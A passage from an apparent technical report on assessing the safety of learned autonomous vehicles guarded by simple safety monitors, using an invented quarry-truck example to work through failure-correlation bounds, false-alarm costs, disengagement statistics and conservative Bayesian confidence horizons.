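Engineers can avoid the wait with fault injection, in which they deliberately cause faults and record whether the guard handles them. At the quarry, a test program could replace the planner's commands with an instruction to continue at 8 m/s while the truck heads toward a foam dummy. At one run every five minutes, 3,000 runs would take 250 hours.

The runs support a claim about the miss rate only if their triggers resemble those in real operation. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, require that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real operation and that there be a sound way to decide whether each one was a success. The relevant cases for a guard are the situations in which the planner fails, and those are not a random sample of driving.

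Suppose that 10% of the trucks' encounters with obstacles happen in dust, and that the planner and the guard each fail in 1 dusty encounter in 100 and 1 clear encounter in 10,000. The guard's pfd over all encounters is then about 1 in 900, and engineers would measure roughly that if they chose test scenes at random from ordinary driving. But about 92% of the planner's failures happen in dust, so the guard misses about 1 in 109 of the encounters in which the planner fails. The test would therefore underestimate the guard's pfd in those encounters by a factor of about eight.

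Engineers could instead base the tests on the justified interventions and the dangerous proposals in the shadow log, matching their mix of dust, slope, speed and obstacle type. They should also report the miss rate for each condition separately, so that others can recalculate the overall rate if the mix changes. Fifteen triggers are too few to establish the mix precisely, and they may not include a rare cause.

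Where the engineers inject the fault also matters. Replacing the planner's commands tests the braking program and the brakes while the scanner has a clear view. Blowing real dust across the road is slower but more valuable, because it tests whether one cause can defeat both systems.

### Why the two failure probabilities cannot be multiplied

In the dust example, the planner and the guard each have a pfd of 0.00109. Multiplying the two gives about 1.2 failures of both per million encounters. The real figure is 10 per million, even if the two fail independently of each other within each kind of weather. (The earlier calculation avoided this mistake by using the guard's miss rate among triggers, not among all encounters.)

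Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula, from earlier work by Littlewood and Miller:

P(both fail) = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Here θ_A is the probability that channel A fails on a particular demand, which is higher for harder demands, and θ_B is the corresponding probability for channel B. The covariance measures how much the two vary together. It is positive when demands that are hard for one channel are also hard for the other. In the dust example, it accounts for nearly 9 of the 10 failures per million. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out that it could be zero or even negative for a particular pair of systems, but researchers have found no simple way to put an upper limit on it.

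The classic evidence that separately built systems fail together comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with each other. The program decides from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested 28th program.

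Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. If the versions had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would be expected to fail together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight versions failed together.

The students had made some of the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is zero. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification for these errors. Shared teaching is also an unlikely explanation, because the common faults they had analysed all involved versions from both universities.

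The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said that running several versions may still improve reliability, but by less than independence would predict. A learned planner and a laser guard differ far more than 27 programs written to one specification, so the factor of ten doesn't apply to the quarry. But after this result, anyone who claims independence has to supply evidence for it.

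The question has become practical again because language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes. Versions written by the same model could well share mistakes too.

### A guard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found that, for a plant with two protection systems, an assessor can multiply one system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) by the probability that the other is imperfect. Their work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system ran about 100,000 lines of software, which was too complex for a believable claim that it had no faults, so its pfd had to be no worse than 10⁻³. The second system was hard-wired and simple enough that it might have had no design faults. An assessor can therefore estimate the probability that it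 is imperfect, which is one minus its probability of perfection.

Let p_A be the probability that channel A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that channel B is imperfect. The argument is short:

1. If B is perfect, it never fails, so the system never fails.
2. The system can therefore fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
3. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
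4. B is either perfect or imperfect for all demands, so a failure of A on one difficult demand does not make B more likely to be imperfect.
5. The system's pfd is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

For example, if A has a pfd of 10⁻³ and B has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. The fourth step would be wrong if p_B were an ordinary pfd, because B could then be more likely to fail on the demands on which A fails.

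The bound depends on several assumptions. Perfection requires more than meeting a written specification, since the specification may be wrong. The analysis leaves out hardware breakdowns and requires the two channels to share very little machinery. A single failure of B also invalidates the argument, because it proves that B is imperfect. Similarly, one missed trigger in the quarry's log would disprove any claim that the guard is perfect.

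### When doubts about the two channels are connected

The argument treats p_A and p_B as known, but an assessor can only have beliefs about them, and those beliefs may be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessor may reasonably wonder whether B's developers misunderstood it too. The assessor's estimates of p_A and p_B then rise together, so multiplying the two average estimates gives too low an answer.

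Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability C that some common fault makes the whole system certain to fail. The bound becomes

C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average beliefs if there is no such fault. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for C, which raises the bound in the example to about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving the channels then brings little benefit. Even if P_A and P_B were both 10⁻⁴, the system's pfd would still be about 10⁻⁵, nearly all of it from C.

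Littlewood and Povyakalo's *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand* takes another approach, which Littlewood and Rushby summarize as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. The method does not assume independent beliefs, but a 15% doubt is large for a claim of such a low pfd.

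Two meanings of p_B are also easy to confuse. Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, distinguishes the proportion of perfect programs in a population from an assessor's confidence that one particular program is perfect. The manager needs the second, confidence in the braking program on the trucks, and a supplier's good record with similar programs is only part of the evidence for it.

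### Applying the result to the trucks

The planner drives continuously, so Littlewood and Rushby's version for monitored systems uses rates instead of probabilities per demand. In the quarry's terms, the mishap rate is at most

M + F × P_B,

where F is the trigger rate, P_B the probability that the guard is imperfect, and M the rate of mishaps caused by anything the planner and guard share. With one trigger per 1,000 hours and 90% confidence that the guard is perfect, the second part comes to one mishap per 10,000 hours. If the guard's design and verification justified 99.9% confidence, it would fall to one per million hours. That could save the manager 3 million hours of driving, because the evidence about the guard comes from its proofs, reviews and tests.

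The quarry's scanner cannot be perfect in the way that a small program can. The braking program may always respond correctly to the distance it receives, but the scanner sometimes fails to detect a rock in dust. Littlewood and Rushby make the same distinction. How well a measured quantity represents the real danger varies from one demand to the next, so an assessor has to treat it as a matter of reliability. In the dust example, misses in dust alone would cause about nine mishaps per million hours, even with a perfect braking program. These mishaps belong in M, and the manager can reduce them only by improving the scanner, watering the roads or stopping work in heavy dust.

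A shared weakness can make a system and its monitor fail together, as happened on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in 2005. Two engines stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer in charge was sending correct commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning system ignored its alarms unless both control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both failures to one mistaken idea about how to judge whether those computers were healthy. They suspect that the designers restricted the alarm to avoid false warnings.

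### False alarms

A guard adds a risk of its own, that it will act when it should not. Littlewood and Rushby include this in the total risk per hour:

c₁(M₁ + F × P_B1) + c₂(M₂ + F_B2 × P_B2).

The first part is the cost of a missed danger, c₁, multiplied by the mishap rate from the last formula. In the second part, c₂ is the cost of a false alarm, M₂ is the rate of false alarms from shared equipment, P_B2 is the probability that the guard has a fault that can cause false alarms, and F_B2 is how often the guard raises false alarms if it has such a fault.

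A missed danger requires the planner to fail first, which is rare, but a false alarm can happen at any moment. Littlewood and Rushby therefore conclude that either false alarms must do little harm or there must be very strong assurance against them, such as a P_B2 of 10⁻⁶. Extensive testing that showed a low F_B2 would relax that requirement.

The quarry's guard has stopped trucks unnecessarily 40 times in a year. If each stop causes a ten-minute delay, the total is less than seven hours, which is a small loss compared with preventing up to 15 collisions. But a hard stop in front of a water tanker could itself cause a collision, and that could outweigh the benefit.

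False alarms can be much more dangerous in the air. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, the pilots were trying to recover an Airbus A300 from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, and therefore as a sign that the equipment carrying the data had failed. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' displays for a time. The monitor worked as specified, so proving its software correct would not have revealed the problem.

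Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculated how often a monitor can raise false alarms before it does more harm than good, when each alarm stops the robot's arm and restarts the task. One of their monitors detected 88% of failures but also interrupted 7.25% of the runs that would have succeeded. They assumed that each restart is a loss equal to ten typical runs. On that assumption, the monitor could interrupt at most 1.01% of good runs and still break even, so the robot would have done better without it. Even a monitor that recognized every failure immediately could interrupt only about 3% of good runs before it stopped being worthwhile.

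Standard measures of detection and timing supported the monitors in 61 of 75 comparisons, but none of the 15 comparisons based on cost showed an advantage over never intervening. The failures in these comparisons were only simulated tasks that ran out of time, with no injury or damage. A quarry guard can be worthwhile with far more false alarms because a collision costs so much more than a delay, but the manager should still do the calculation with the site's own costs.

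### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures that separate a monitor's benefits from its costs:

- Safety gain is the average improvement in safety when the monitor is added to the system.
- Residual hazard is the difference in safety between the monitored system and one whose learned component makes no mistakes.
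- Availability cost is the average amount of useful work lost because of the monitor.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the learned component without a guard. For instance, engineers might replay 1,000 difficult quarry scenes and find 50 collisions without the guard and 2 with it. If they score each collision as 1, the safety gain is 0.048 per scene and the residual hazard is 0.002 per scene. If the guard also reduces the rock delivered in those scenes by 6%, the availability cost is 0.06.

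A monitor's measured performance depends on what the engineers score. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car whose emergency brakes rely on a network that detects pedestrians. They ran the simulation 53 times with image faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels, and each time a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. They scored the network's monitor first on whether it caught errors, and then on whether the car hit anyone.

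| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors by the network | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and lost driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor prevented only half the accidents and reduced driving time by 80%, although judging it by the network's errors makes it look effective, with little loss of driving time. The loss was so large partly because an alarm stopped the car for the rest of the run, so one early false alarm could waste nearly the whole run. With a different recovery action, the same monitor would have reduced driving time by a different amount.

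Safety gain can be negative. Guerin and colleagues also tested a monitor that rejects dangerous emergency landing sites for a drone. If it wrongly rejects a good site, the drone may have to land somewhere worse, so a false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability.

A later study of camera-based aircraft landing, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), applied the same measures to several monitors together. Without the monitors, the network made errors on about 20% of images. The monitors correctly rejected about half of the sources of error but reduced availability by about 0.3. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what the aircraft can do after a rejection, for example whether it has enough fuel for another approach.

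### Counting disengagements

The best-known public record of interventions comes from self-driving cars in California. A disengagement occurs when a test car's automated driving stops and the human safety driver takes over. The car can start one when it detects a fault or has low confidence in its next action, or the driver, acting as the guard, can start one to prevent danger.

The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include an example that uses 110 disengagements in 1.4 million miles to derive a sample claim that the car will have at most 89 crashes per million miles, with 95% confidence. If the distance was nearer 1.45 million miles, 89 per million is also the 95% upper limit on the disengagement rate. The example therefore appears to count every disengagement as a crash.

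This is far too pessimistic in one respect. Bloomfield and colleagues cite simulations by Google and Waymo in which about 1 in 5 manual disengagements would have led to a collision without the driver. If that fraction applied to all 110 disengagements, the car alone would have had 22 collisions, or about 15 per million miles. Nobody knows whether it applies to the disengagements that the car started. For comparison, the templates give two rates for human drivers in the United States, about 2 and 4.7 crashes per million miles.

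Even so, 89 is not a safe upper limit, because the count misses some failures. A car can crash without a disengagement, or make a serious mistake that nobody notices because the road happens to be empty. The count also leaves out how often the driver reacted too late, so it cannot show how safe the car was with its driver.

Trends are just as hard to interpret. The lowest rate among manufacturers fell from 195 disengagements per million miles in 2016 to 76 in 2019. The technology probably improved, but Bloomfield and colleagues list other possible reasons for a change in the rate. A company might test more on highways and less in crowded streets, or change the threshold at which the car gives up control. Drivers may take over less often as they come to trust the car, even if the software is the same. Some manufacturers also did not count manual disengagements they considered unnecessary.

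The quarry can avoid most of these problems because one operator controls the whole record. The manager can keep the guard's settings fixed, separately record the hours driven in dust, in rain and on slopes, and log every intervention with the software version and the reviewers' verdict. If justified interventions then fell from 15 in the first year to 5 in the second, over the same hours and conditions, that would be fairly good evidence of a better planner. But a failing scanner could cause the same drop, so somebody should regularly drive each truck at a foam dummy to check that the guard still stops it.

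## Calculating how much more operation the evidence supports

By the end of the 24-month pilot, the quarry's five trucks have driven 120 truck-months without a mishap, and the supplier would like to sell more of them. The manager has to decide how much further operation that record justifies. The bootstrapping method of Bishop and colleagues gives the answer as a confidence horizon, the amount of future operation for which the required confidence of no mishap still holds. (All the quarry figures in this section are invented or calculated from invented ones.)

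### Why the claim covers a finite period

The usual approach puts an upper limit on the failure rate. By the RAND calculation, 120 truck-months without a mishap give 95% confidence that the rate is below one mishap per 40 truck-months. If the manager then treats that limit as the true rate, the chance of another 120 mishap-free truck-months is only 5%, and nobody would extend a pilot with odds that low.

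Bishop and colleagues consider this needlessly pessimistic, because it ignores the possibility that the guarded truck has no dangerous design fault. They also argue that a regulator or an insurer is interested in the rate only as a way to judge whether there will be an accident during the period they are about to authorise.

Let P be the prior probability that the guarded system's pfd is zero. A system with a pfd of zero never has a mishap, so the chance of no mishap over any future period is at least P. If P is 0.9, operation without mishaps can only raise the manager's confidence from 0.9. The claim covers only mishaps caused by the design of the self-driving function, not those caused by burst tyres or reckless human drivers.

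### Deriving the bound

An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible range of the pfd. Few assessors could say how much likelier a pfd between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 20,000 is than one between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 40,000. They usually pick a mathematically convenient curve, and when the record contains no failures, the answer depends heavily on that choice. Conservative Bayesian inference asks the assessor only for P and assumes the worst about everything else. It works as follows:

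1. Suppose the system has met T demands without a mishap, and the manager wants to run it for another kT demands.
2. If the system is imperfect, it has some pfd q above zero. Its chance of surviving the first T demands was (1 − q)ᵀ. Call this x.
3. Its chance of surviving the past and the future together is xᵏ⁺¹, since together they contain k + 1 times as many demands.
4. A perfect system survives both for certain. Before any operation, the probability of a clean past was therefore P + (1 − P)x, and the probability of a clean past and a clean future was P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹.
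5. Dividing the second by the first gives the probability of a clean future, given the clean past.
6. The assessor does not know x, so the method takes the value between 0 and 1 that gives the lowest answer:

confidence ≥ minimum over x of [P + (1 − P)xᵏ⁺¹] / [P + (1 − P)x].

Spreading the remaining belief over many values of x cannot lower the answer, because the average of xᵏ⁺¹ is at least as large as the (k+1)th power of the average of x. The worst case therefore puts all of that belief on a single value of x.

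The worst fault has an intermediate value of x, because a fault with x close to 0 would almost certainly have caused a mishap already, and one with x close to 1 is so rare that it probably won't cause one in future either. With P = 0.9 and k = 5, the minimum is at x = 0.69, where the top of the fraction is 0.911 and the bottom is 0.969, so the confidence is 0.94. In the quarry, this fault would cause a mishap about once every 320 truck-months. It would have had a 69% chance of causing no mishap during the pilot, and would have an 84% chance of causing one in the next 600 truck-months.

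We can also turn the formula round to find the P that a manager needs for a required confidence C. At the minimum, C equals (k + 1)xᵏ, which gives

x = (C / (k + 1))^(1/k) and P / (1 − P) = C·x·k / [(k + 1)(1 − C)].

For C = 0.95 and k = 5, x is 0.692 and P is 0.92. These are some of the values that Bishop and colleagues list:

| Future operation as a multiple of past operation (k) | P needed for 90% confidence | P needed for 95% | P needed for 99% |
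|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| 0.04 | 0.0092 | 0.071 | 0.53 |

In the top row, P is almost as high as the confidence it supports, so a claim about a very long future depends almost entirely on what the assessor believed at the start. The operating record contributes much more to claims about short periods. An assessor who gives the system an even chance of being perfect can be 95% confident that it will run without failure for a further period one fifth as long as its operation so far.

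With P = 0.92, the quarry's 120 truck-months support another 600, which would take five trucks ten years. The result is just as useful during a pilot. After four months, the five trucks have driven 20 truck-months, which support another 100, exactly enough to complete the 24-month pilot.

On the first morning, however, T is zero and the manager has only the 92%. The worst-case risk of a mishap at some point is 8%, and no calculation can reduce it before the trucks have operated. A manager who wants 95% from the start needs a P of 0.95. Alternatively, the manager could keep people off the haul roads for the first four months, so that an early mishap would damage only equipment.

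### Where the starting confidence comes from

P could not come from the planner alone. If P is zero, the bound is also zero, however long the clean record, because in the worst case the system was almost certain to crash and avoided it by luck. If an assessor generously gave the planner a 7% chance of containing no dangerous fault, the pilot would support about 4.8 more truck-months at 95% confidence, which is less than a month for five trucks.

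A simple guard changes this because P describes the whole guarded truck. If the braking program has no design fault, the scanner always gives it the right distance, and stopping is a safe response to every hazard on the site, the planner cannot cause a collision, however many faults it has. The assessor can therefore concentrate on verifying the small braking program and checking that the hazard analysis is complete. With a 5% doubt about the program and a 3% doubt about everything else, P is at least 0.92. This figure would no longer apply if the site removed the guard.

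The assessor still has to quantify those doubts. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to have no safety faults after long use. The assessor then lowers that figure to allow for flaws in the data. Simulated operation without failures can raise it.

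The horizon is sensitive to the value of P. If a second assessor puts P at 0.82 instead of 0.92, the horizon falls from 600 truck-months to 120. Honest reviewers of the same braking program could defend either value, so the manager should calculate the horizon for the whole range of values that reviewers would accept and plan on the shortest.

### Turning truck-months into calendar time

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Suppose the supplier sells the same truck to very similar quarries, and ten new trucks enter service at the start of each month after the pilot. The fleet drives 15 truck-months in the first month, 25 in the second and 105 in the tenth. The total reaches 600 truck-months after ten months, so the fleet uses up in that time a horizon that would have lasted the original trucks ten years.

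Bishop and colleagues work through this closed-site example and also find that the horizon drops to about ten months. They regard the horizon as a time buffer for making the next decision, and worry about growth that shrinks it too far. To prevent this, they propose adding three vehicles a month for the first year and ten a month after that, which keeps the horizon from falling below 15.4 months. By our arithmetic, the horizon is shortest about six months into the slower phase, when it already includes the planned increase.

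There is a simple formula for a fleet that grows steadily from nothing. If r vehicles enter service each month, the fleet completes rt²/2 vehicle-months in t months. The horizon h ends when the total reaches k + 1 times that amount:

r(t + h)²/2 = (k + 1)·rt²/2, so h = (√(k + 1) − 1)·t.

For k = 5 the factor is 1.45, so a year of growth without a mishap supports about 17 more months of growth at the same rate. The production rate cancels out, so the horizon in calendar time is the same whether a factory makes ten trucks a month or 100, provided the rate stays constant.

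A sudden increase in production shortens the horizon. In one of their examples, a manufacturer quadruples production after five years, and the horizon drops from 7.2 years to 4.5. It returns to its old length by year eight because the extra vehicles also collect evidence faster. Once the manufacturer retires old vehicles as quickly as it adds new ones, the fleet stops growing and the factor returns to k.

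### When the pfd is small instead of zero

The quarry does not quite meet the condition for using P. Even with a perfect braking program, the scanner's misses in dust would cause about nine mishaps per million hours. At 250 hours per truck per month, 600 truck-months are 150,000 hours, in which these misses alone would cause more than one mishap on average. Even the pilot would have had about a 24% chance of at least one. A manager who took P = 0.92 from the verification of the braking program without accounting for the scanner would have been badly overconfident.

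Bishop and colleagues offer a more general version in which P is the assessor's confidence that the pfd is below some very small limit. The earlier results still hold approximately, as long as the limit multiplied by the amount of future operation is negligible. For the dust problem to add no more than half a percentage point to the risk over 150,000 hours, it would have to cause less than one mishap per 30 million hours. The site would probably have to stop the trucks whenever the dust is thick enough to matter, and test that its dust meters detect this reliably.

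The same approximation applies to cautious road tests. Suppose a developer is 80% confident that its cars cause no more than one accident per 100 million kilometres, and requires 90% confidence of no accident during the tests. This gives k = 3. If one car drives 10,000 km in the first month without an accident, the developer can run three cars in the second month and could run nine in the third. The total is then 13 car-months, which support another 39, or 4.3 months for nine cars. The approximation is acceptable for roughly the first 100 car-months, over which an accident rate at the assumed limit adds a risk of about 1%.

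Over longer periods, the limit keeps the method's predictions from improving. If an assessor starts with a limit of 1 in 1,000, the method will still predict as if the pfd were 1 in 1,000 even after a billion demands without a mishap. Developers therefore need to keep collecting other evidence, such as simulations and proofs of particular properties, that justifies a smaller limit.

### The open-road estimate

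Strong prior confidence also reduces the distance that self-driving cars must cover to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, considered a developer that aims for a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers and is 90% confident, before any road tests, of having achieved it. They calculated that 69 million miles without a death would then justify 95% confidence that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. That is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation.

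We can check this with odds. The developer starts at 9 to 1 in favour of having met the goal and needs 19 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 2.1. In the worst case, cars that miss the goal are only just more dangerous than human drivers, which makes them hard to tell apart from safe ones. Each clean mile then multiplies the odds by about 1 + 1.08 × 10⁻⁸. Dividing ln(2.1), about 0.75, by 1.08 × 10⁻⁸ gives 69 million clean miles.

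A developer who is only 10% confident at the start needs 476 million miles, more than in the RAND calculation. So the method doesn't always reduce the miles needed, and any reduction comes entirely from the prior belief. The strong belief this requires is extraordinary for a car that has never been on a public road. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from conventional safety subsystems that back up the learned driver, but they say how to justify a strong enough belief is unsolved. The 69 million figure is best read as showing how much a good guard would reduce the miles needed if somebody could verify the guard.

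Less demanding targets are achievable. Given the same 90% confidence that a vehicle meets a goal of one failure per 10,000 miles, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are enough to support a claim of one failure per 1,000 miles.

### What has to stay the same

All these calculations assume that the pfd will not change. That is only certain if the vehicle and its use stay the same. This is more realistic in a mine than on public roads, because operators of closed sites traditionally avoid changing critical functions. Retraining the planner changes the vehicle, so evidence from the earlier version needs separate treatment.

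Past demands must also represent future ones. If the pilot started in April, the four months of driving used to support the other twenty would cover only spring and summer, and would provide no evidence about icy ramps. The manager should recalculate the horizon using only the hours driven in comparable conditions. Selling to other quarries raises the same problem, since a site with steeper roads or finer dust would present demands that were absent from the pilot.

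Evidence from old conditions can still count in part if there is good reason to believe that the new conditions are no worse. The developer who needed 69 million miles might have driven them in one city. Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate that if the developer is certain a second city is no more dangerous, the cars can move there without further tests. If the developer is 99% sure, the cars need about 19 million more miles without a death in the new city. At 80%, they need about 170 million, more than twice the distance they had already driven.

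Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, apply the same idea to a car that moves from winter to summer driving in one city. They assume 90% confidence that summer is no worse than winter, and in their example 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count for only about 120 summer ones. They base the 90% on the share of scenarios with adverse conditions, which is 14% in winter and 9% in summer. These shares support the belief that summer is no worse, but they do not explain why the confidence should be 90% and not 80% or 99%. In a quarry even that belief is doubtful, because summer brings less ice but more dust.

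### After a mishap

A single mishap reduces P to zero, which lowers the bound and leaves the manager with no confidence horizon. Bishop and colleagues find this reasonable in the early stages. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometres, having one in the first 100,000 should cause alarm.

The same rule becomes unworkable for a large fleet on public roads. Cars with an acceptable pfd of 1 in 100 million have a 10% chance of at least one mishap in their first 10 million demands, and a 50% chance in the first 70 million. If a mishap occurs at that stage, the basic method cannot show whether the cars are worse than intended or were unlucky.

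Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference to records that contain failures. Under their formula, if a death followed the 69 million miles without one, the cars would have to drive about 1.5 billion more miles without another before the original claim was justified again. The number is so large because the method also makes the most pessimistic assumption about how a death should count against the cars. It assumes that cars which meet the goal would kill someone only once in 10¹⁵ miles, the lowest rate the assessor considers possible, so a death is very strong evidence that the tested cars do not meet it.

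*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies failures of the guard itself. In its example, a monitor repeatedly decides whether to allow the learned component's proposal or intervene, and it can err by missing a danger or raising a false alarm. The assessor starts with 90% confidence that the monitor's error rate is very low and requires 95% confidence that the rate does not exceed a claimed limit. The monitor makes one error after about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions.

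If the log records only that an error happened, the monitor needs roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence. If the log also records the kind of error, the monitor needs about 10¹³ in the worst case. If the assessor thinks it possible that a good monitor would never make that kind of error, no number of correct decisions is enough. A less detailed log therefore leads to a more optimistic conclusion, even though the assessor's method is conservative. Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the result for every combination of error types that the log allows and using the lowest result.

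The quarry's log already separates missed triggers from false stops, which avoids this problem. After a real mishap, though, the supplier would probably change the software instead of driving on to rebuild confidence in the old version. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a learned system may make its pfd rise and fall without lasting improvement.

### Whether software failures have a probability

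Some engineers reject this way of reasoning entirely. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, argue that software does not fail at random as worn parts do, and that its chance of success usually differs between runs. They imagine a program that adds one to a counter each time it runs, and gives a wrong answer when the counter passes 65,535 and returns to zero. After 65,535 correct runs, a statistician would be very confident in the program, but it would fail on the next run. Another program mishandles 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fail on 29 February 2020.

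They also object to adding up hours from many copies, since a million copies that run for an hour each give no evidence about the second hour. The same applies to truck-months. A hundred trucks could complete 120 truck-months in about five weeks, but that would give no evidence about winter or about a fault that appears after a month without a restart.

The standards also disagree on this. IEC 61508 accepts statistical evidence from operation, while DO-178C, the aviation guideline, does not let engineers derive a failure rate from the level of rigour used in development. Daniels and Tudor prefer the aviation approach, together with formal proof and better requirements. They point out that no airliner has been lost in passenger service because software developed to the aviation guideline failed to implement its requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software did what its requirements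 specified, but the requirements were unsafe.

Salako and Zhao (2022) give part of the answer in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*. They add a second unknown to the calculation, the probability λ that one failure is followed directly by another. If λ equals the pfd, the tests are independent, and if it is higher, failures and successes cluster. An assessor can then assign, say, a 5% probability to clustering instead of having to assume there is none.

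Even this small doubt has a large effect. Confidence rises with the first failure-free tests, much as it would if they were independent, but then peaks and falls towards zero. With extreme clustering, a system whose pfd is just over 1 in 10,000 has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many there are. A very long run of tests without a failure therefore starts to look like evidence of clustering instead of reliability. Salako and Zhao show that assessors need not assume independence, but also confirm that assuming it can make an assessment far too optimistic.

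In their model, every test still has the same overall chance of failure, so it does not cover the leap-year program, which is safe on some dates and certain to fail on another. They acknowledge that the model cannot represent changes over time, and the objection still holds on that point.

The dispute matters much less when the guard may be perfect. A perfect system survives any sequence of demands, whether or not they are independent, so a clean record can never lower the probability of perfection. With P = 0.92, the manager's confidence of no mishap stays at 92% or more even if every imperfect system has a hidden leap-year fault. The statistical assumptions are needed only for the rise from 92% to 95%. In early results from Salako and Zhao, the two calculations also agree much more closely when the assessor allows some chance of a zero pfd.

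Daniels and Tudor accept that the usual assumption might be justified for a simple software interlock that stores nothing between runs. The quarry's braking program is close to that, since it mostly compares the current speed with the current clear distance, but it may contain a timer or a dust setting that persists from one check to the next. The reviewers should look for these in the code, because a counter that takes three years to overflow could easily go unnoticed in two years of driving without a failure.

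## Keeping confidence when the component is retrained

After the pilot, the supplier offers the quarry a retrained planner. It has learned from the logs of all five trucks, and in the supplier's simulator it makes far fewer dangerous proposals than the old one. But the 120 truck-months without a mishap belong to its predecessor. Retraining changes many of the numbers in a network at once, and nobody can tell from those numbers which behaviour has changed. Strictly, the manager has a new component with no record at all. (All the quarry figures in this section are invented or calculated from invented ones.)

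As Salako, Strigini and Zhao explain in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (2021), IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. They find this too strict, because a small change can make a system much less reliable but rarely does. The old record is therefore still relevant, but it is hard to decide how relevant.

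A recall of Waymo's taxis illustrates the danger. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus moved off again while the bus's lights were still flashing, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the American road safety regulator, NHTSA. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* reports that the recall covers software from the 20 August 2025 release until the 5 November release, so the fault presumably arrived with an update. Waymo told the regulator that every affected car had the corrected software by 17 November. A year later the regulator opened a new inquiry because most of the incidents it had identified happened after that date, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of the filing, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The inquiry has not reached a finding, and Waymo says it has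 had no citations since March.

### A better driver in a less safe car

The quarry's guard has not changed, but its measured miss rate can be multiplied by the new planner's trigger rate only if the miss rate stays the same with that planner. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether a guard's performance carries over in this way in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*.

Terrosi and colleagues used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving. A single network handled all the driving, from perception to control, and learned by trial and error. The guard was a conventional program with its own laser sensor. It compared successive scans to estimate how fast the car was approaching an object, and braked if the object was too close for that speed. The researchers saved the network at five stages of its training and tested each version on the same 2,400 scenarios. These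 consisted of 150 trips, each run at four levels of traffic, with four random variations at each level.

Each version first drove without the guard until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each run that crashed exactly, but let the guard brake only in the last two seconds before the crash. They set this limit because an early false alarm could otherwise have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard. The guard's coverage is the share of crashes it prevented, or one minus its miss rate.

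In normal traffic, training reduced the network's crash rate without the guard from 0.95 per kilometre at stage 1 to 0.29 at stage 5. Over the same stages, the guard's coverage fell from 76% to 57%. Stages 2 and 5 produced the two safest drivers:

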